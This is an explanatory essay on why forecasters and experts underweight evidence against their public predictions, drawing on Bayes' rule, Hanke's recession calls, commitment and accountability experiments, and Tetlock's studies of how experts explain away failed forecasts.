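# How attachment to a public prediction can block updating, in forecasting and in science

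## What updating requires and how attachment interferes

Economists, political analysts and scientists who make public predictions eventually see evidence against them. Updating means changing one's confidence in a claim in response to new evidence, and probability theory gives an exact rule for how large the change should be. People often change their confidence less than the rule requires. One suspected cause is public commitment, which means having stated a position under one's own name to people who can later check it.

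The economist Steve Hanke, of Johns Hopkins University, spent much of 2022 forecasting an American recession. In June he called a 65% chance "pretty reasonable" (Kitco News, *65 percent chance of recession*, 2022). He raised his estimate to about 80% by September (Taylor, *Recession odds just skyrocketed up to 80%, says former Reagan economist*, 2022) and to 90% by late October (Kitco News, *90% chance a ‘pretty big recession' strikes by 2023*, 2022). His main reason was that growth in the money supply had slowed sharply after the pandemic boom. In April 2023 he said the recession was "baked in the cake".

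The recession Hanke had forecast did not come. NBER, the research bureau whose committee dates American recessions, lists none after the short one of early 2020. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote to Hanke to ask how the miss had changed his understanding of the economy, and published the answer in *Whassup with those economists who predicted a recession that then didn't happen?* (2024). "We changed our forecast, but not our model," Hanke replied. Surplus money from the pandemic was running out more slowly than he and his co-author John Greenwood had assumed, and they now expected the recession in late 2024. That November he expected it in 2025, according to Sor, in *Why one veteran economist is doubling down on his 2025 recession call*. Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, reported another economist's warning of a future recession, under a headline about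 a "booming economy".

Hanke raised his forecast by 25 points in under five months while he read the news as favourable to it, and when the forecast failed, he moved the date and kept the theory. That might be attachment, or it might be a fair reading of the evidence by someone whose theory had done well on inflation. Hanke told Gelman that in 2021 he and Greenwood had predicted that inflation would peak at 9%, and it peaked at 9.1%. We can't tell which explanation is right from the dates alone. We would first need a measure of how much a forecaster should update.

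### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, in the form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets out, connects the two:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

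"Prior" means before the evidence and "posterior" means after it. The more familiar version of the rule finds the posterior probability of a claim by multiplying the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by the claim's prior probability, then dividing by the overall probability of the evidence. Dividing this formula for the claim by the same formula for its negation gives the odds form, which is attractive because the overall probability of the evidence cancels and nobody has to work it out.

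Suppose an economist publicly forecasts an 80% chance of a recession within the year, which is odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. A few months later, jobs and output figures come in strong. In this invented example, figures that strong appear 10% of the time when a recession is coming and 80% of the time when one isn't. They are therefore eight times more likely if no recession is coming, which makes the likelihood ratio 1/8. Multiplying the original odds by 1/8 gives new odds of 1 to 2, so the economist should lower the forecast to about 33%.

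Now suppose the economist announces a new forecast of 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Dividing 2.33 by the original 4 gives 0.58, or about 1/1.7. This ten-point cut would be right if the figures were about 1.7 times likelier if the claim is false, but they are eight times likelier.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and this gives a convenient way to state the shortfall:

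log posterior odds = log prior odds + w × log likelihood ratio

Here *w* is the weight a person gives to the evidence. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1. The economist who stops at 70% has given the evidence a weight of 0.26.

This reasoning depends on the likelihood ratio of eight, which people can dispute outside a laboratory. Much of the argument after a failed forecast is about that ratio. Hanke wrote to Gelman that changes in the money supply typically act after 6 to 18 months, and sometimes later. If the timing is that loose, a year without a recession is not very surprising, so the likelihood ratio is closer to one and confidence in the theory should fall only a little. But the loose timing was also a reason not to assign 90% probability to a particular date.

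### Attachment and its two forms

Attachment means giving evidence against a claim less weight because one has staked one's self-image or reputation on the claim. Someone who gives contrary figures a weight of 0.26 shows no attachment if they would have given them the same weight with no forecast on record. Detecting attachment therefore requires comparing the weights a person would give with and without a forecast on record, but in an ordinary career only one of them can be observed.

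Attachment to a prediction can keep a person's private belief from changing, or only their public report. In the first case, the economist looks at the figures, finds reasons to discount them, and sincerely thinks that a recession is 70% likely. In the second, the economist privately lowers the estimate to 33% but still says 70% in public. The audience hears the same forecast either way, though the economist's savings might reveal the difference, since someone who privately expects growth has no reason to move them into cash for safety. Better reasoning about evidence would not help an economist who has already reasoned correctly and does not want to say so, but an anonymous channel might. The channel would make no difference to an economist who believes the 70%.

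*Changing a View Is Not Amending a Record* (2026) uses a simulation to separate private updating from public correction. Artificial agents first see a fragment of information about an alleged hostile act, and some of them make a statement about it. Later, every agent receives and accepts the full context. From then on, the model holds each agent's private evaluation fixed and lets social feedback affect only what the agent chooses to express, so any remaining difference in public correction must arise on the public side. Because this result follows from the model's design, it is not evidence of how often real people behave this way, but it does show that an uncorrected public record is compatible with complete private updating. Economists who model reputation are interested in the same gap. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025), for instance, starts from "the reputational incentive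 to stand by an opinion" and studies an expert whose first opinion is already on record when a colleague's view arrives.

Researchers can try to tell the two forms apart by collecting a public and a private forecast from the same person on the same day, keeping the private one anonymous and paying for accuracy. If the private forecast is 33% and the public one is still 70%, the person has changed their belief but not their public forecast. If both are still 70%, the belief hasn't changed. The second result is harder to interpret because a belief can stay the same for several reasons other than attachment.

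### A strong prior

A forecaster who starts at 95% has odds of 19 to 1. The same jobs and output figures, given their full weight, bring those odds to 19 to 8, which is 70%. Two economists can thus arrive at the same 70% after the same news, one having updated perfectly and the other having ignored three quarters of the evidence. Only the starting number separates them, and this is why a dated probability is worth so much more to a later critic than a phrase about cake. (Whether it was reasonable to start at 95% is a different matter, and there are good reasons for persistence as well as bad ones.)

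When the likelihood ratio is disputed, one can ask the forecaster to state it before the evidence arrives. A forecaster with a strong prior can say in January that good figures would be eight times as likely without a recession as with one, and can give the same ratio in July when the figures are in. If the forecaster gives a ratio of 1.7 in July instead, the strength of the prior does not explain the change.

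Kozakiewicz used a similar principle in an experiment that compared people's reactions to signals they really received with the beliefs they stated for hypothetical ones. People reacted very differently to real good news and real bad news. The comparison let Kozakiewicz separate the effect of news being welcome or unwelcome from other sources of distortion. The experiment is a good test for motivated reading of evidence in general, but it cannot by itself show that the motive comes from a public stake, since people may dislike bad news even when they have made no public prediction.

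Being sure also seems to make people give less weight to evidence, even when it should make no difference. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2024), students saw a grid of 100 black and white squares, with each white square standing for a successful project. The share of white squares was the prior probability that a project picked at random was a success. The grid appeared for a quarter of a second in one condition and for up to 30 seconds in the other, which gave students time to count. They then saw the result of a test that was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and earned $3 for a posterior within three points of the correct one. A Bayesian's average posterior depends only on the average of the priors they consider possible, so doubt about the exact count should not affect it. But when students had time to count, they were more confident, put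 more weight on the prior and less on the test, and under-updated more. This happened with no reputation at stake, so a forecaster who underweights contrary evidence may simply be very sure. A fair test of whether attachment to a public prediction contributes would compare the forecaster with someone equally sure who has published nothing.

### General under-reaction

People also underreact to strong evidence when they have nothing at stake except accuracy. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) told 500 online participants that a computer had picked one of two equally likely decks of cards, and how many diamonds and spades each deck held. Participants saw one card and gave the probability of each deck, with a chance at a bonus for accuracy. The experimenters varied the strength of the evidence across 16 levels. Participants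 overreacted to weak evidence, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as it was, and underreacted to strong evidence. They were about right when the card should have moved them from 50% to 64%, which means it was a little under twice as likely to come from one deck as from the other.

Augenblick and colleagues fit the pattern with a simple curve. If S is the true strength of the evidence (the absolute logarithm of its likelihood ratio), people perceive a strength of about 0.88 × S^0.76. In the worked example, people would perceive evidence of 8 to 1 as about 4.7 to 1, so the forecast would fall from 80% to 46% instead of 33%. Ordinary under-reaction would therefore account for 13 of the 37 points by which the 70% forecaster falls short, and the other 24 need another explanation. Augenblick and colleagues also found the pattern where money was at stake, in more than five million sports-betting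 transactions and in prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. There was too much movement long before the outcome, when news tends to be weak, and too little shortly before it.

I would not lean hard on the 46%, though, because the direction of the error depends on the question.

Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, showed participants one month's share-price growth for an invented company that was either good or bad. When asked how likely the company was to be good, participants under-reacted in 61% of answers and over-reacted in 24%. When asked what growth they expected the next month, they over-reacted in 54% and under-reacted in 40%, although the correct answer was the same number in both tasks. A baseline for ordinary under-reaction therefore has to come from the same kind of question the forecaster faced. In 30% of the answers about the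 company's quality, participants did not update at all, so an unchanged forecast is weak evidence of attachment.

A better test compares how a person treats their own forecast with how they treat someone else's. A tester could show the economist a stranger's 80% forecast with the same jobs and output figures, and ask what the stranger's forecast should now be. A person who under-reacts to all evidence will say about 46% for both forecasts, while an attached person will say 46% for the stranger's and 70% for their own. The same person must have gathered the evidence in both cases, because people tend to discount information that others collected. Weak evidence can also help distinguish attachment from general under-reaction. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fit, people over-react to weak signals, including those against their forecast, whereas an attached forecaster should under-react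 to weak signals against their forecast.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that agrees with existing beliefs. Chan and colleagues list it separately from conservatism, the general tendency to under-react, and from motivated beliefs. People can show confirmation bias even when they have no stake in a belief. Someone who expects a recession but has never told anyone can still dismiss good jobs figures and give too much weight to bad ones. Confirmation bias would produce Hanke's quick climb to 90% and slow retreat, but so would attachment.

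Asking an economist about a stranger's forecast can distinguish attachment from confirmation bias only if the economist shares the stranger's view. Confirmation bias should then lead the economist to discount evidence against both forecasts equally, while attachment should protect only the economist's own. A cleaner test is to take people who hold the same belief with the same confidence, have a random half state it publicly, and then show everyone the same contrary evidence. Any extra discounting among those who spoke comes from having spoken, which is the reasoning behind experiments on commitment. A gap between a person's public and private forecasts is also informative, because confirmation bias distorts what people think but gives them no reason to say something different.

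### Why a record cuts both ways

These comparisons mostly require a dated, numerical forecast from a named person, so vague forecasters can't be checked this way. If Hanke had said in 2022 only that trouble lay ahead, Gelman would have had nothing to ask about, and nobody could say whether the later forecasts had moved too little.

But publishing a dated number also puts the forecaster's reputation at risk. Before publishing the 80%, the economist in the example could have moved to 33% without that risk. Afterwards, the same change means telling readers that the published view was probably wrong, and some of them will remember. Recording a prediction makes errors visible, but that visibility may also cause the attachment. If so, putting more predictions on record could catch more errors while making forecasters slower to admit them. Letting forecasters revise in private could make it easier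 for them to change their minds, but leave the public with the old number.

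## How stating a prediction changes the way later evidence is judged

Psychologists and economists have run randomised experiments on commitment since the 1950s, mostly on students. They have explained the results by three motives: people want to be consistent with what they said, to look consistent to whoever heard it, and to keep a good opinion of themselves. The distinction matters because making a forecast anonymous would weaken only the wish to look consistent.

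### Being consistent with oneself

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, asked 54 people, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. An estimate within 5% of the true number earned €10, and every further five percentage points of error reduced the payment by 50 cents. In one group, 28 people looked at the bowl and wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded. The other 26 looked for about as long but wrote nothing. Then everyone unexpectedly received a sheet with the average estimate of an earlier group, 2,615, and a note that such averages are often close to the truth. People who had already written an estimate could revise it, and the rest now gave their only one.

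Only 5 of the 28 first estimates were closer to the truth than the hint of 2,615, so most of the people who wrote them could have gained by moving towards it. Many didn't move at all. In the group that had written nothing, 54% of final estimates fell within about 300 of the hint, compared with 28% in the group that had committed to a number. The committed group's final estimates were also 512 peas further from the truth on average, which cost roughly €1.50 at the experiment's rates. If writing made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time.

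Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, again found that people who write down an initial estimate end up with substantially less accurate beliefs. They attribute this to an internal desire to be consistent, but that conclusion depends on ruling out several other explanations.

One possible explanation is that people who have to write a number down may look harder at the bowl, and so be right to trust their own estimate more and the hint less. But looking harder should have produced better estimates, and theirs were worse. Another possibility is that any first impression, written or not, affects how people judge later evidence. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) propose that people form a tentative leaning towards an option and then distort later information to fit it. But the people who wrote nothing had looked at the same bowl and presumably had a rough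 number in mind too, so a leaning can explain the gap between the groups only if writing it down made it stronger.

Anchoring is harder to dismiss. A number people have just seen can pull their later estimates toward it, even when the number is random. For example, people who have just seen a high number on a wheel give higher answers to an unrelated question. Falk and Zimmermann distinguish anchoring from consistency because an anchor comes from outside, while a first estimate is the person's own statement. The distinction is fair, but a number that someone has just written down might affect their next answer in the same way as a random one. Adding a third group that copied out a stranger's estimate before seeing the hint would help separate anchoring from consistency.

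In the pea experiment, the experimenter walked round the table recording first estimates, so anyone who then changed their number did so in front of a witness. The results therefore cannot show whether people wanted to be consistent or only to appear consistent. In 2011 Falk and Zimmermann leaned towards the wish to appear consistent, using a model in which people stick to earlier choices because consistency is a sign of skill, but by 2018 they favoured an internal desire to be consistent.

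Even an offhand first statement can influence later decisions. In another of the 2011 experiments, 64 people filled in a questionnaire, and half of the questionnaires included a hypothetical question about how much of €15 the person would give to charity. The average answer was €4.27. The experimenters then gave everyone a real €15 and invited donations, without reminding anyone of the earlier question. People who had answered it gave €5.38 on average, about 30% less than the €7.63 given by the others. About two thirds of those who had named a figure gave exactly that amount. Giving a journalist an off-the-cuff recession probability could influence an economist's later judgments in a similar way.

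Falk and Zimmermann also ran an experiment with a general principle instead of a number. They described a horrible murder to 95 students and asked whether the murderer should stay in prison for life. Of the students who answered only this question, 92% agreed, compared with 68% of those who had first said whether they agreed that everybody deserves a second chance. Someone who has endorsed a broad theory may likewise feel bound by it in particular cases. But only 26 of the 47 students asked about second chances had endorsed the principle, and merely reading about the idea may have made some of them more merciful.

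### Looking consistent to others

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) compared private and public commitment directly. Its 101 students did a task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people say which of three lines is as long as a given line. The right answer is easy to see, but in 12 of every 18 rounds the other participants all seemed to choose the same wrong line. Some students sat face to face with these others, who were working for the experimenters. The rest sat behind partitions and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel.

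Deutsch and Gerard had some students simply give their answers. Others first wrote down their own judgement, before they knew what anyone else had chosen. In the public version, these students signed the sheet and handed it to the experimenter. In a private version, they left it unsigned and threw it away afterwards. In a still more private version, used only behind the partitions, they wrote on a toy pad and erased each judgement after the round by lifting the plastic cover, so that nobody else could see it.

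Behind the partitions, students who wrote nothing went along with the group's wrong answer 5.92 times on average, compared with 3.90 times for those with the erasable pad and 1.38 for those with signed sheets. Writing an answer that nobody else would see thus prevented about two errors, and writing it on a signed sheet prevented about four and a half. On these figures, a little under half of the effect of public commitment occurs without an audience.

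The results from the unsigned sheets complicate this, because students who used them made 1.37 errors on average, the same as students who signed. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that people writing in ink on paper felt somebody might see it, whatever the experimenter had told them. But the permanence of the record may matter more than the audience, since students with paper could look back over their earlier judgements, while those with the pad erased theirs after every round. Face to face, students who wrote nothing averaged 7.08 errors, those with unsigned sheets 1.67 and those with signed sheets 2.52, so signing again did not reduce errors. The clear advantage of public over private commitment therefore rests on a comparison between 11 students who used the erasable pad and 13 who signed their sheets.

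Commitment made these students more accurate because the people contradicting them were wrong. In the pea experiment, it made people less accurate because the earlier group's average was better than most of their own guesses. In both cases, people who had written down a judgement gave less weight to what others thought. A forecaster who has published a number can't limit this effect to other people's confident mistakes, so they may also discount useful information.

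Pressure from other people can also work against commitment. Deutsch and Gerard told some students, who sat behind partitions and wrote nothing down, that they were a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. These students averaged 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as students in the same setting who were not a team, even though every error hurt the team's chances. Seven of the fifteen mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. An economist at a bank may therefore feel pulled towards both last month's published forecast and colleagues' current views, and both pulls may have little to do with the latest figures.

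### Audience and timing

Deutsch and Gerard counted people's answers, which doesn't show what they were thinking when they gave them. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) studied that thinking in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale, and the others marked their position first. In both groups, some participants expected complete anonymity, and the rest expected to explain and justify their positions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Of those expecting a conversation, some knew the other person was liberal, some knew the person was conservative, and some knew nothing about the person's views.

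The researchers scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, a measure of how many sides of a question a person sees and how well the person connects them. Someone who calls the death penalty barbaric and wonders how anyone could disagree scores 1. Someone who feels that some crimes demand it, but also worries about executing an innocent person, scores 3. To score 5, a person must connect the considerations, for instance by supporting the penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is beyond doubt. The score does not depend on which position the person takes. Nobody in the experiment scored 7.

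Average integrative complexity in the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues:

| Participant expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face a stranger with unknown views raised the complexity of people's thinking by about half a point if they had not yet taken a position. They seem to have anticipated objections from several directions. The same expectation lowered complexity by a quarter of a point among people who had already taken a position. Tetlock and colleagues had predicted this reversal, and the interaction was statistically strong (p < 0.001). They call the response of the already committed group defensive bolstering, which means thinking about how to justify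 a position already taken instead of testing it.

Tetlock and colleagues had also expected some bolstering among people who took a position anonymously, but they found none. The scores of 1.56 and 1.64 are statistically indistinguishable. This fits poorly with the idea that an internal desire for consistency operates whenever someone has written something down. However, the two lines of work measured different things. A person can think about the death penalty in as many dimensions as before and still be reluctant to change a number, and the erasable pad did make some difference to people's answers. The most plausible reading is that private commitment modestly affects answers, and that an audience adds to this effect and also narrows the thinking behind those answers.

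The experimenters had promised to keep the written thoughts confidential, and only the marked positions were to go to the conversation partner. Bolstering therefore seems to affect what people think in private as well as what they say. But people expecting an argument in a few minutes have a good reason to rehearse one side of it. They might think more evenly after the conversation, but the experiment ended too early to test this.

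Dogmatic participants wrote simpler thoughts overall, but taking a position did not make them more defensive than other people. The participants belonged to a mostly liberal group, and among those who had taken a position and expected to defend it to a conservative, the more socially anxious ones wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts.

No one in this experiment received new evidence, so it measured the quality of people's thinking rather than updating. Even the most complex group averaged about 2, closer to seeing one side than to weighing two. The experiment adds to the pea experiment by showing that it matters when accountability begins. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes earlier experiments in which people learned, before they saw any evidence, that they would have to justify their judgement to someone whose views they did not know. In a mock legal case, these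 people relied less on their first impressions, and in a task about predicting personality, they were less overconfident and more accurate.

Even early accountability can make people more susceptible to irrelevant facts. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to judge people from short descriptions, for example to predict the university grades of a student who studied 3 or 31 hours a week. Some descriptions also included facts that other students had rated as useless, such as how often he played tennis. An irrelevant fact has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not change the prediction. People nonetheless tend to move towards an average grade when they read such facts, and those who expected to justify their predictions moved further. They also responded more to additional relevant facts, so the pressure to justify a judgement had made them use more of the information without making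 them better at telling which of it was useful.

Anyone who forecasts the same thing repeatedly soon has an earlier prediction to defend. An economist preparing a first public recession forecast has not yet taken a stand, so expecting hostile questions may improve the forecast. A month later, expecting questions from the same audience may instead lead the economist to look for reasons why the first number was right.

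### Escalating commitment

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action because one has already committed to it. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) in which decision-makers were most likely to increase spending on a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Accountable participants also found it harder to write off money already spent and to admit a mistake.

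The threatened managers may have talked themselves into believing in the policy, but their spending alone does not show that they did. A manager who will lose the job if the policy fails has little to lose by spending more of somebody else's money on a small chance that it recovers. Such a manager could update perfectly and still escalate. Spending, like a public report, may not match private belief, so finding out what the managers believed would require asking them in private how likely they thought the policy was to succeed.

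In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers reviewed the wider research on accountability for American intelligence agencies, whose analysts make forecasts. In some studies, accountability improved the calibration of probability estimates (how closely the stated chances match how often things happen) and made people attend more to evidence against their hypotheses. In others, it made people more defensive and led them to keep putting money into failing projects.

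Part of the difference may lie in what people are held accountable for. An agency can judge analysts by whether their forecasts come true (outcome accountability) or by how well they handled the evidence (process accountability). Tetlock and Mellers report the worry that outcome accountability pushes analysts to make safe consensus forecasts or, when it is too late to retreat, to commit more deeply to a forecast that was mistaken from the start. An analyst judged on process can in principle report a large revision as good work. But critics of process accountability expect it to decay into ritual, with analysts putting their effort into persuading superiors that they are rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers leave open which mixture of the two is best and call for controlled trials inside the agencies.

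### Protecting one's self-image

A person who changes a long-held view may also lose part of their self-image, which has little to do with consistency. Someone who thinks of themselves as a tough-minded conservative, or as the economist who understands money, has a reason to resist evidence that would make this harder to believe. Claude Steele's theory of self-affirmation predicts that the resistance should weaken if the person first thinks about another source of self-worth, such as being a good friend. Cognitive dissonance theory does not obviously predict this, because it attributes the discomfort to the inconsistency between a belief and the evidence against it, which being a good friend does not resolve.

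*When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (Cohen, Aronson and Steele, 2000) describes three studies that tested the prediction. The first involved 72 students with strong views for or against the death penalty. Half wrote about times when a trait they valued, such as a sense of humour, had made them feel good about themselves. The other half listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. All the students then read a fake scientific report the researchers had written, with evidence against their own view. Supporters of the death penalty, for example, read that murder rates had risen in 12 of 14 states after its adoption, and opponents read that they had fallen.

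The students who had written about a valued trait responded more favourably to the report than the other students did, on a combined measure that included how reasonable and well informed they thought its authors were. But their views on the death penalty moved only slightly further, by 1.74 points on a 13-point scale compared with 1.56 for the other students. Cohen and colleagues suggested that the general attitude was too closely tied to people's values and social groups for a short essay to make it easier to change.

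They therefore tried something stronger in the second study, giving 80 students a test of "social perceptiveness" and falsely telling half of them that they had scored in the top 5%. These students moved 1.93 points towards the report on a 7-point scale, compared with 1.25 for students who received no score. Of those given the flattering score, 62% moved by two points or more. Even without it, 40% made a shift that large after reading one article.

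The third study gave 64 students with strong opinions on abortion a transcript of a debate about it. After reading it, half wrote about their most important value and the others about a value that mattered little to them. Students usually rated the debater on their own side higher, by 1.74 points on a 9-point scale, but the gap was only 1.00 among those who had written about their most important value. The debate also reinforced this group's opinions less. The gap narrowed mostly because they gave their own side's debater lower ratings. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that feeling good makes people agreeable, since agreeable people would not have judged an ally more harshly.

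The statistical evidence is weak. The first study found no significant effect on the measure closest to updating. The second passed the usual 5% threshold only narrowly. If the true effect is the size Cohen and colleagues observed, a repeat with the same number of students would pass that threshold only about half the time. The third study's result is a little stronger, but its sample is no larger. Three studies with effects in the same direction are better evidence than one, but an organisation would be unwise to adopt self-affirmation exercises for its forecasters because of them.

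These studies also cannot show whether the affirmed students ended up with better beliefs. The reports were fictitious and the students could not check them, so nobody can calculate how much a careful reader should have changed their beliefs. The results support the narrower claim that part of the resistance to contrary evidence comes from a threat to self-image. The students answered in confidence and had no public prediction to defend, so this part of the resistance would presumably remain if forecasters could revise anonymously.

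### From students to experts

These experiments assigned people to conditions at random, which studies of experts' careers cannot do. In the pea experiment, chance decided who wrote down a number, so a difference in prior confidence is unlikely to explain why those people made less use of a good hint. Stating a judgement can therefore cause people to give later evidence less weight, even when they don't care about the subject and have only just met the audience.

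The size of the effect is much harder to generalize beyond these experiments. Participants in the pea-counting study had been committed to their answers for only a few minutes. An economist may have spent twenty years on a theory, taught it, hired people who believe it and built a public reputation on it, all of which probably makes it harder to abandon. Experimenters cannot randomly assign twenty-year commitments. The closest thing in these studies is the students' existing views on the death penalty. A short essay changed how the students judged the evidence but did not change those views. That result is consistent with deeper attachment, but also with the views resting on moral grounds to which murder rates are irrelevant.

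An experienced forecaster could be correct to give little weight to news that contradicts an earlier forecast, because the forecast may rest on more information than the news does. In the pea experiment, by contrast, the first guesses were mostly worse than the hint, so ignoring the hint was a mistake for most of the people who did it. The experimenters could identify that mistake because they knew how many peas were in the bowl, whereas the weight that new economic figures deserve is open to dispute.

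Higher stakes do not necessarily make people cling more to a stated prediction. Professionals whose clients pay for accuracy have a reason to revise that a student with €10 at stake lacks, and they have years of practice at revising. But they may also be more reluctant to revise, because clients and journalists keep their old forecasts on file, while the student never sees the experimenter again. These considerations do not establish whether laboratory studies overestimate or underestimate the effect for professionals. An employer or forecasting website could measure it directly by asking a random half of its forecasters to publish their first number on a new question and the other half to submit it in confidence, then comparing how far each half revises when the next figures arrive.

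## How failed predictions are explained away

An expert whose forecast fails can accept every fact about what happened and still keep the theory behind the forecast, by arguing that the facts do not count against it. Examples of such arguments are "it nearly happened" and "it will happen later". The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls them belief-system defences. He heard many of them in an almost 20-year project in which he asked experts for numerical forecasts of political and economic events and questioned them again after the outcomes. The 284 participants commented or advised on such matters for a living, according to *Everybody’s an Expert*, Menand's review of Tetlock's book about the project, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

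### Seven defences

LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven defences that the experts in the book used when their predictions failed. Most are familiar from public life. An expert can say that the conditions for the prediction never held. Supporters of rapid market reform in Russia expected it to bring growth, and when output fell for most of the 1990s, many said the government had never carried the reforms through. An expert can also blame a shock from outside the theory, as economists who had forecast steady American growth for 2020 could blame the pandemic.

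Many experts whose predictions fail say they were nearly right. In 1988 some specialists on the Soviet Union told Tetlock that the Communist Party would still be in power five years later. After the party fell, they tended to stress how close its hardliners had come to succeeding in the coup attempt of August 1991. Others say they were right but early. Hanke, for example, repeatedly pushed back the date of the American recession he had predicted.

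Another defence is that nobody can predict such things. Geoffrey Wood, an economist who had warned of inflation in 2010, used a limited version of it when he told Bloomberg News (2014) that timing is "close to totally unpredictable". Some experts say they made the right mistake, meaning that the opposite error would have been worse. In a public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) described hearing this from people who had been wrong about the Iraq War. Some forecasters say they were unlucky. On the morning of the 2016 American presidential election, the website FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning, and its staff could fairly point out that events with a 29% chance happen quite often.

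These arguments have different effects on the likelihood ratio. If the Russian government never carried out the reforms, a shrinking economy is about as probable whether the theory behind them is right or wrong, so the expert needs to revise little or nothing. A coup that nearly succeeded moves the ratio closer to one, but not all the way. Bad luck does not change the ratio. The Huffington Post's model gave Trump about a 2% chance, so his victory favoured FiveThirtyEight's model over that one by roughly 14 to 1, even if both teams were unlucky. The "right mistake" defence does not affect the ratio either, because a government can be right to prepare for a danger and still need to lower its estimate of that danger afterwards. Experts who blame the unpredictability of politics also concede, perhaps unintentionally, that their original confidence was unjustified.

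### Reputational bets

Tetlock wanted to measure how much a failed forecast should have lowered an expert's confidence in their theory, without relying on his own opinion of the evidence. He therefore used the experts' own estimates, in what he called reputational bets. Before the outcome, each expert stated how likely it was that their view of the forces at work was correct. They also stated how likely the outcome was if that view was correct, and how likely it was if the main rival view was correct instead. The ratio of these last two numbers is the likelihood ratio. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident each expert should now be in their view, and compared that with how confident they said they were.

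Suppose that in 1988 a specialist on the Soviet Union is 80% confident that the regime is fundamentally stable. The specialist gives the Communist Party a 10% chance of losing power within five years if this view is right, and a 50% chance if the rival view is right. The party then loses power within that time. The likelihood ratio is 1/5, which lowers the specialist's odds from 4 to 1 to 4 to 5, so confidence should fall from 80% to 44%.

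How much of the revision they should have made experts actually made depended on how they thought. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. He took the labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. When their forecasts failed, LeCompte reports, hedgehogs made 19% of the revision they should have made and foxes made 59%. At those rates, the invented specialist would end at 73% as a hedgehog and at 59% as a fox. When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs made 80% of the upward revision and foxes made 60%.

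The hedgehogs' unequal treatment of good and bad news can cancel out the effect of a failure. Suppose the specialist makes two bets like this one, winning the first and losing the second. The loss is strong evidence, but the win is weak evidence because the regime's survival was fairly likely on both views (90% and 50%). Bayes' rule would lower the specialist's confidence from 80% to 59% after both bets. Someone revising at the foxes' rates would finish at about 66%, and someone revising at the hedgehogs' rates would be back at 80%.

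The foxes updated too little by about the same proportion whether they were right or wrong, which looks like people's usual under-reaction to strong evidence. General under-reaction cannot explain the hedgehogs' results, because it would also have weakened their response to evidence that they were right. But Tetlock had no comparison group that could separate attachment to a prediction from confirmation bias. He also did not publish the experts' names, so they had committed themselves to a researcher rather than to the public.

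The benchmark is open to some dispute. Experts who watched the Soviet Union for five years learned much more than whether the party fell, and some of that may have supported their original view. They also had to say what a rival theory implied, and people who reject a theory may understand it poorly. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose that opposing schools negotiate such bets, so that each can say what its own theory implies. These problems could explain part of the hedgehogs' shortfall when they were wrong, but it is hard to see why the same problems would almost disappear when the hedgehogs were right.

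Experts also remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and other people's as less accurate, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes. *Expert Political Judgment* notes that it is hard to tell people they got something wrong if they think they got it right. A faulty memory can have the same effect as an excuse. If the hypothetical specialist remembers giving the party's fall a 30% chance instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio becomes 3/5, and the drop in confidence required by Bayes' rule shrinks from 36 points to 9. The specialist could then apply the rule perfectly and still make only a quarter of the correct revision.

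### When the excuse is true

Some defences are correct. The 1991 coup might have worked if its leaders had been more determined, and a theory that was nearly right deserves more confidence than one that was badly wrong. But Tetlock argues that experts use the "nearly" argument selectively. *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998) reports two studies in which he tested this on professional observers of world politics.

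In one study, Tetlock asked experts about moments when history might easily have taken another course. They tended to deny that an alternative had nearly happened when admitting it would have undermined their preferred explanation of events. For instance, someone who credits nuclear deterrence with keeping the Cold War peaceful has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis nearly ended in nuclear war. In the other study, on forecasts, experts whose predictions had failed readily accepted close calls, because they could then say that the outcome they predicted had almost happened. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who scored high on a measure of their need for closure and simplicity, a style of thinking similar to that of the hedgehogs.

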